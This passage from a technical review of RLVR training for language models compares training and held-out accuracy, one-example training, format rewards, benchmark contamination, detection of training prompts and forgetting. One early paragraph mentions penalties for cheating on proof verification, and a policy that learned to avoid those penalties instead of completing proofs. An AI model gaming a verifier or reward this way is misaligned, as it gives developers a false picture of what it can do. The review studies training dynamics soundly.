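Training and held-out accuracy diverge in two other experiments in the same paper. In one, the model also had to submit a patch that fixed the bug. Its success rate rose from 52.7% to 82.4% on training issues in 35 steps, and from 59.6% to 72.5% on held-out issues. Those steps covered the training issues at most about three times, but the model had already practised writing verified programs for the same issues before the run. Of the 109 held-out issues, 62 came from projects absent from training, so the slower held-out improvement may reflect unfamiliar projects as well as overfitting to particular issues.

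In the other experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced GRPO's group comparison with a second network that predicts the reward, as in proximal policy optimisation. Training reward rose while held-out success fell. They found that the second network learned to predict the large penalties for cheating better than the partial credit for progress, so the policy learned to avoid penalties instead of completing proofs. Avoiding penalties can raise reward on new tasks too, so the divergence may come from comparing reward with success rather than from reusing prompts.

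### Training on one problem

With a single training problem, any training score says almost nothing about new problems, and the bounds derived earlier are vacuous. Yet Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, found large improvements in this setting. (This is a different Wang from the author of *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.)

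The main single-problem experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a question asking for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2048, which is about 12.7, but the reference answer is 12.8. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model sampled eight answers to each copy, for a total of 1,024 rollouts per step. At its best checkpoint, the model scored 74.0% on MATH-500, up from 36.0% before training. Training on 1,209 problems, including this one, gave 75.2%.

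Before training, the model answered 12.8 to the sail problem only 6.3% of the time. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100. The gap between training accuracy and MATH-500 accuracy went from about −30 points to +26 while MATH-500 accuracy rose by 38 points, so a large gap can accompany a large real improvement.

Test accuracy kept rising after training accuracy levelled off. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem as the only training example, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Overfitting eventually appeared in the text of the answers, after about 1,400 steps for the sail problem and 1,800 for the geometry problem, or roughly 1.4 and 1.8 million rollouts. At step 1,860, the model's answers to the sail problem mixed correct working with meaningless text in several languages, while its answers to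 test problems were still readable and accurate.

GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer passes, so continued learning needs occasional failures. At 99.5% accuracy, about 4% of groups of eight contain a failure, or about five of the 128 groups in each batch. Wang and colleagues attribute these failures to an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. Without the bonus, the model improved little after step 150.

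The choice of problem mattered little. Wang and colleagues trained on each of 14 problems separately, and 12 of them raised MATH-500 accuracy by at least 28 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points. One of these had a wrong stored answer and the other was too hard, so the model almost never earned a reward on either.

### Why one problem can be enough

A model can hardly learn algebra, probability and number theory from the correct answer to one problem about a sail. Wang and colleagues consider three sources of the improvement: a better answer format, skills already present in the base model, and the entropy bonus.

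Format accounts for most of it. Only 59.6% of the base model's answers to MATH-500 contained a final answer in a box, as the verifier requires. By step 60 the share was 97.4%, and accuracy had already reached 69.8%. Only 4.2 of the 38 points came later. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues rewarded every answer that the verifier could parse, whether right or wrong. With the same sail problem, this gave:

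| Reward | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Any answer in the right format | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

The format reward alone reproduces 80% of the gain on MATH-500 and two thirds of the average gain.

"Format" here includes finishing a response without getting stuck in repetition, as well as boxing an answer the model already had. Wang and colleagues also asked another model to judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere, and the base model still scored only 35.8%. Up to about 40% of its responses ended in repetition, so many probably never reached a usable answer. Training that stops this repetition improves accuracy without teaching the model any mathematics.

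Some evidence that the model already had the skills comes from the sail problem, where the base model usually completed every step before the cube root. Training on a geometry problem raised algebra accuracy from 37.1% to 89.5%, a gain that is hard to explain as newly learned content. Showing the model the solved sail problem in its prompt, without any training, raised MATH-500 accuracy to 59.0%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the same prompt raised it from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% that training achieved.

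The problem's content still makes some difference. When Wang and colleagues trained on the cube root alone, MATH-500 accuracy reached 65.4%, the same as with the format reward. They suggest that the full sail problem gives the model more varied reasoning to explore.

Results on other models also suggest that the base model matters a great deal. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 40.8% to 45.8% with one-example training, and to 43.2% with training on all 1,209 problems. Qwen also did better than Llama in the experiments by Rahman and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues, described earlier.

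Adding the entropy bonus to the rest of the objective had a smaller effect, raising MATH-500 accuracy from 70.8% to 74.8%. With no reward, training with the bonus still raised accuracy to 63.4% after 20 steps, but longer training soon turned the output into random text and accuracy fell to zero. Since 63.4% is close to the accuracy reached with the format reward, Wang and colleagues suspect that the bonus also works mainly by fixing the output format.

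They also compared the late improvement with grokking, in which a network memorises its training data and only much later does well on new data. Grokking depends heavily on regularisation such as weight decay, which keeps weights small. Weight decay made no significant difference here, so the resemblance is probably superficial.

### When the benchmark is not new

Contamination makes a gap look smaller because some of the supposedly new problems were in the training set. Suppose a policy solves 90% of its training problems and 50% of new problems, and a fifth of a benchmark comes from the training set. Its benchmark score is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 50 = 58%, and the measured gap is 32 points instead of 40. Huang and colleagues found overlaps of this kind in open training sets.

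Contamination in pre-training is harder to detect because the base model may have seen both the training problems and the benchmark. RLVR could then raise the benchmark score by improving the model's recall of memorised answers.

Rewards that carry no information about the right answer help to test where an improvement comes from. Wang and colleagues replaced the stored answer to the sail problem with an arbitrary large number that the model could not guess, and MATH-500 accuracy still rose 28 points to 64.4%. The verifier cannot have taught the model anything about correct answers, so the gain must come from the rest of the objective acting on what the model already had. The result is similar to that of the entropy bonus alone and could reflect better formatting, recall of memorised answers or both. Accuracy reached only 57.0% when the replacement was 4, a wrong answer that the model could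 guess.

The same comparison changes how to interpret experiments with noisy labels. Training on the 1,209 problems with random wrong answers for 90% of them gave 67.8%, but a reward for format alone gave 65.0% on the same problems. The 2.8-point difference is weak evidence that training tolerates wrong labels.

Testing on an examination newer than the model partially checks whether gains come from recall. Qwen2.5-Math dates from 2024, before the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). After training on the 1,209 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model went from 12.1% to 25.8% on AIME 2024 and from 6.7% to 14.6% on AIME 2025. Accuracy roughly doubled on both, so recall of old examinations cannot be the whole explanation. The smaller percentage-point gain on AIME 2025 would fit some contamination of AIME 2024, but two sets of 30 problems are far too small to establish it.

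### Answers to trained prompts become more alike

Training can change a model's answers to individual training prompts in ways that accuracy does not show. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps and repeatedly sampled 32 answers to each of 300 training prompts. The answers to a given prompt became steadily more alike in wording, logic and meaning.

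Answers to unseen prompts also converged, but less than answers to trained prompts. The researchers counted three-word sequences that expressed a step of symbolic reasoning and recurred in at least half of the answers to a prompt. Between steps 50 and 200, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for trained prompts and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. The similar counts at step 50 suggest that the two groups of prompts were comparable.

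Zhang and colleagues turned this difference into a test of whether a prompt was in the training set:

1. Sample several answers to the prompt.
2. For each pair of answers, compute the edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other, and divide it by the length of the longer answer.
3. Find each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the smallest of these distances. A low value suggests that the model trained on the prompt.

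The test needs no access to the model's probabilities or to the base model. Its AUC, the chance that a random trained prompt has a smaller distance than a random unseen one, averaged 0.70 over eight models. Guessing would give 0.50, and the best older method averaged 0.60. An AUC of 0.70 is too low to tell confidently whether a model trained on a particular prompt, but it could be quite informative for a whole benchmark. If the distances are roughly normal, the means for trained and unseen prompts differ by about 0.74 standard deviations, which is about five standard errors with 100 prompts in each group.

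Part of this performance may come from the choice of unseen prompts. For the four publicly released models, Zhang and colleagues took the unseen prompts mostly from hard competitions, and answers to hard problems may vary more regardless of training. The average AUC was 0.72 for those models and 0.68 for four models in a more controlled setting. A developer checking a benchmark for contamination this way would need a comparison set of similar difficulty.

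### Solved problems that the policy later fails

Average accuracy can also hide losses, because newly solved problems offset them. In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, with GRPO on about 123,000 problems. Validation accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, but the number of validation problems that the model had once solved and now failed kept rising until step 200. At 256 problems per step, 200 steps is less than half of one pass through the training set, so reused prompts cannot be the cause.

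The proposed explanation is that mastered prompts contribute no reward gradient, while updates for other prompts change the same weights and can lower pass rates on the mastered ones. Qin and colleagues retested prompts on which every rollout had once passed, and in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%), some rollouts passed and others failed.

Random variation could produce both figures without any forgetting. If a policy's pass rate on a prompt stays at 0.97, all eight rollouts will pass 78% of the time, so 22% of later checks would find at least one failure. If validation answers vary randomly and the policy solves every problem half the time, a quarter of the problems will be "solved earlier, failed now" at the second evaluation. That share approaches a half as evaluations accumulate.

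Qin and colleagues provide more convincing evidence from a controlled comparison. Starting from one shared checkpoint, they returned mastered prompts to training either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further the share of prompts solved in all 16 attempts fell below the share under immediate review. Their method, ReMind, uses about 2% of the training prompts for such reviews, and it raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 60.25% to 64.06%. Occasional review therefore seems to help with mastered prompts, but the evidence does not establish how many of them a model stops solving in a normal run.

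### When the gap has opened

Comparing changes within each run removes constant differences in difficulty. The clearest intervals, in percentage points, are these:

| Run and interval | Passes by the end | Change in training score | Change in held-out score | Main complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, patches, start to step 35 | up to 3 | +29.7 | +12.8 | Many held-out issues come from new projects |
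| Tan, filtered tasks, steps 120 to 150 | 7 | −10.7 | −15.0 | Interval starts at the best held-out score |
| Tan, original tasks, steps 430 to 500 | 13 | +15.7 | −4.2 | Same, and training scores may be single batches |
| Chen and colleagues, passes 5 to 20 | 20 | +8.4 | about 0 | Sampling settings may differ |

With hundreds or thousands of problems, training and held-out accuracy usually rose together for the first few passes. They separated most clearly in the runs that reused their prompts a dozen times or more. They separated sooner in the patch experiment, but it also had the largest known difference between training and held-out problems. None of these studies varied the number of passes alone, so the association with reuse is plausible but not established.

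Even where the gap grew, held-out accuracy mostly levelled off or fell by a few points. It fell steeply only in Tan's filtered run, where accuracy on the training tasks fell steeply too. In these experiments, training for too long mainly wasted steps and, in the MATH run, narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

A developer could measure the gap directly for the finished policy with little computation. Before training, the developer would randomly set aside 500 problems from the training collection. After training, the policy would answer these and 500 of the problems it trained on, eight times each, at the same temperature and with the same verifier. That takes 8,000 rollouts, fewer than the one-example run generates in eight steps.
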